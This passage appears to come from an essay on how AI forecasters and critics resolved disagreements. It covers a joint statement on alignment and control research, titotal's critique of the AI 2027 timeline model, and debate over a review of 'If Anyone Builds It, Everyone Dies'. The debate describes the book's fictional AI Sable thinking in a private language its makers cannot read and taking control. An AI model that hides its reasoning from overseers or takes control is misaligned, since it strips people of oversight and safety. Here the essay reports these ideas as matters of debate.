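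The overlap on policy is more substantial. Both groups want governments to require the leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and want independent auditors to test systems during training as well as at the end. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. These proposals are specific enough for a legislator to turn into a bill, and the groups can support them despite their different forecasts. For example, both would consider it dangerous for a company to secretly build an AI that improved itself rapidly, even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence.

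For alignment researchers, the most useful agreement is that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems. Both groups support research on reading models' written reasoning, reverse-engineering their internal workings, helping people supervise difficult tasks, and understanding how training carries over to new situations. They also think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other defences ready. The AI Futures Project had earlier criticised Narayanan and Kapoor for relying on control. In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor call alignment helpful, and the AI Futures Project accepts that control can work for weaker systems. The statement doesn't explain whether anyone changed their mind or both groups already held these views. Either way, proponents of these research agendas now know that Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to funding alignment research,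 although they do object to depending on alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. Proponents seldom name a condition for failure this clearly. Part of the concession follows from the definition of strong AGI, since a world where machines do everything better and more cheaply could hardly be normal. The condition may also be hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, so if a company announced that it had built strong AGI in a data centre, they could reply that a system untested in the real world does not qualify.

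One reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each group's view. The statement doesn't list such evidence. Its authors wrote that they were still working together on ways to tell early which future was coming, and called this an important subject for research.

### The critique of AI 2027's timeline model

*AI 2027* came with code for estimating when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A computational physicist who posts as titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published on 19 June 2025. He had corresponded with the model's authors about errors, and Lifland checked the critique for factual mistakes before publication. Lifland disagreed about methods but accepted some criticisms and promised several changes.

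One of the model's two methods starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, judged by how long they take people. The model sets this length at 15 minutes in 2025 and assumes that it first doubles in 4.5 months. In the version titotal found most questionable, each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The authors had described this rule in words, and titotal worked out what it implies. The time needed for *n* doublings is:

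4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The first ten doublings take about 29 months and the next ten take about 10 months. The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings follow, because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero. On this curve, AI can complete tasks of any length before the end of 2029. The limit would be the same even if AI could do only a nanosecond's work in 2025 and a superhuman coder had to do a trillion years' worth.

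The accelerating curve also reduces how much disagreements between the forecasters affect the predicted date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put the threshold at six weeks. If every doubling of task length took 4.5 months, getting from the lower threshold to the higher would take about 28 months. On the accelerating curve, it takes between six and eight months.

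Someone could defend such a curve as an approximation that works for a few years, as titotal acknowledged, and the model does switch to another method once AI reaches the threshold. But he wanted evidence for this particular curve and thought the authors' reasons were weak. For example, they had cited the fact that companies now release models sooner after training them as support for faster-than-exponential growth. He pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster in public than it is, so this was, if anything, evidence against their claim. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

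The model was also changing while titotal wrote about it. On 8 June, when most of the critique was finished, Lifland released an update that dealt with some of the objections, including the lack of uncertainty about the 10 per cent figure. The critique opens with a note about the update and links to an archived copy of the method it examines, so readers can see which version each objection applies to. In it, titotal also asked readers to give the authors time to answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for letting them respond first.

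The authors answered briefly in a comment and later at length. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they admitted to "important limitations and a few outright errors". With Lifland's assumptions, the method based on task length had given a median forecast of August 2027 for a superhuman coder. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved that forecast to November 2029. In the LessWrong copy of the response, the authors still rejected most of titotal's criticisms and his verdict that the model was bad. They argued that judgment combined with an imperfect model is better than judgment alone.

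A delay of 27 months is an unusually clear result for criticism of this kind. Early contact may have helped, and the subject also helped, because both sides could run the same 300 or so lines of code and see what happened when they changed an assumption. The critique still took a great deal of work. It is nearly as long as the document it criticises, and titotal wrote it in his spare time.

### The review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

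Two months before Asterisk published the joint statement, it published *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Collier found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. She does not mention consulting either author before publishing her review.

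Collier originally wrote that everything in the book depended on the intelligence explosion, also known as FOOM, in which an AI rapidly improves itself until it surpasses all of humanity. She added that the authors barely explained this idea. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's argument does not need an explosion. In the story told in the book's middle chapters, the AI improves itself only modestly until it has already taken control. Harms says the authors wrote it that way on purpose, to show that the danger doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement.

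In a comment under Harms's post, Collier agreed that her wording was "not accurate". She had drafted finer distinctions but then settled on the most extreme version. She still believed that the book's argument depends on some large, sudden difference between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. Otherwise, she argued, people could learn from their failures with weaker systems, and the authors could not be certain that every attempt at alignment would fail. This exchange took place in September, at most about three weeks after the review.

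Collier also revised the review itself, so new readers see the correction without searching the comments. The passage about the explosion now discusses "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from below human ability to above it, and includes Yudkowsky's response that his arguments don't depend on this either. But she kept another claim Harms had disputed, that Yudkowsky and Soares think studying current AI can teach us nothing. Harms thought they saw such research as useful but far short of what is needed, and noted that they call the people who study models' internal workings heroes.

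Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to have changed anything in response, and a printed book is harder to revise than a model. The critic and one of the book's defenders did make concessions. Harms agreed with Collier that the book does not prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, though he had never expected it to. He had also misread her claim that existing techniques make openly hostile chatbots rare, answering as if she thought researchers had solved alignment for current models. When a reader pointed this out, Harms thanked him and regretted letting anger turn into snark.

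According to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Jeffrey Ladish, another defender of the book, told Collier he was surprised that she had not passed the authors' ideological Turing test. He thought she had come close to a criticism he would make himself. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass very quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent years in between. Ladish thought people might be able to use AI systems in this range to help with alignment research. Collier's review had mentioned the failed expectation, but most of the replies were about FOOM.

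Commenters then argued about Sable, the AI in the book's story. Collier wrote that Sable invents a private language its makers cannot read and thinks in it. One reader objected that the engineers had built this ability into Sable from the start. Collier accepted that she should have been more specific, but quoted a later passage in which Sable's thoughts drift into something like a new language. Another reader agreed that she had made a mistake but thought a corrected version would support her argument equally well.

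Collier complained that people who knew MIRI's arguments well were defending a stronger case than the one in the book. They were in effect steelmanning it, perhaps without noticing, because they could fill its gaps from memory. A reviewer has to judge the case as written, particularly when the book is meant for people who have never heard of MIRI. But Collier had also attributed beliefs to the authors, and the book alone isn't always enough to establish what they believe.

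If Collier had sent MIRI a one-paragraph summary of the book's argument, somebody there would probably have crossed out the intelligence explosion. The dispute about sudden change would have remained. The philosopher Will MacAskill also thought the book relied on a jump in ability, and Scott Alexander, who recommended it, thought its authors did imagine an AI that becomes dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. Yudkowsky knows best whether he believes in a jump, but his readers can judge as well as he can whether his conclusion follows without one.
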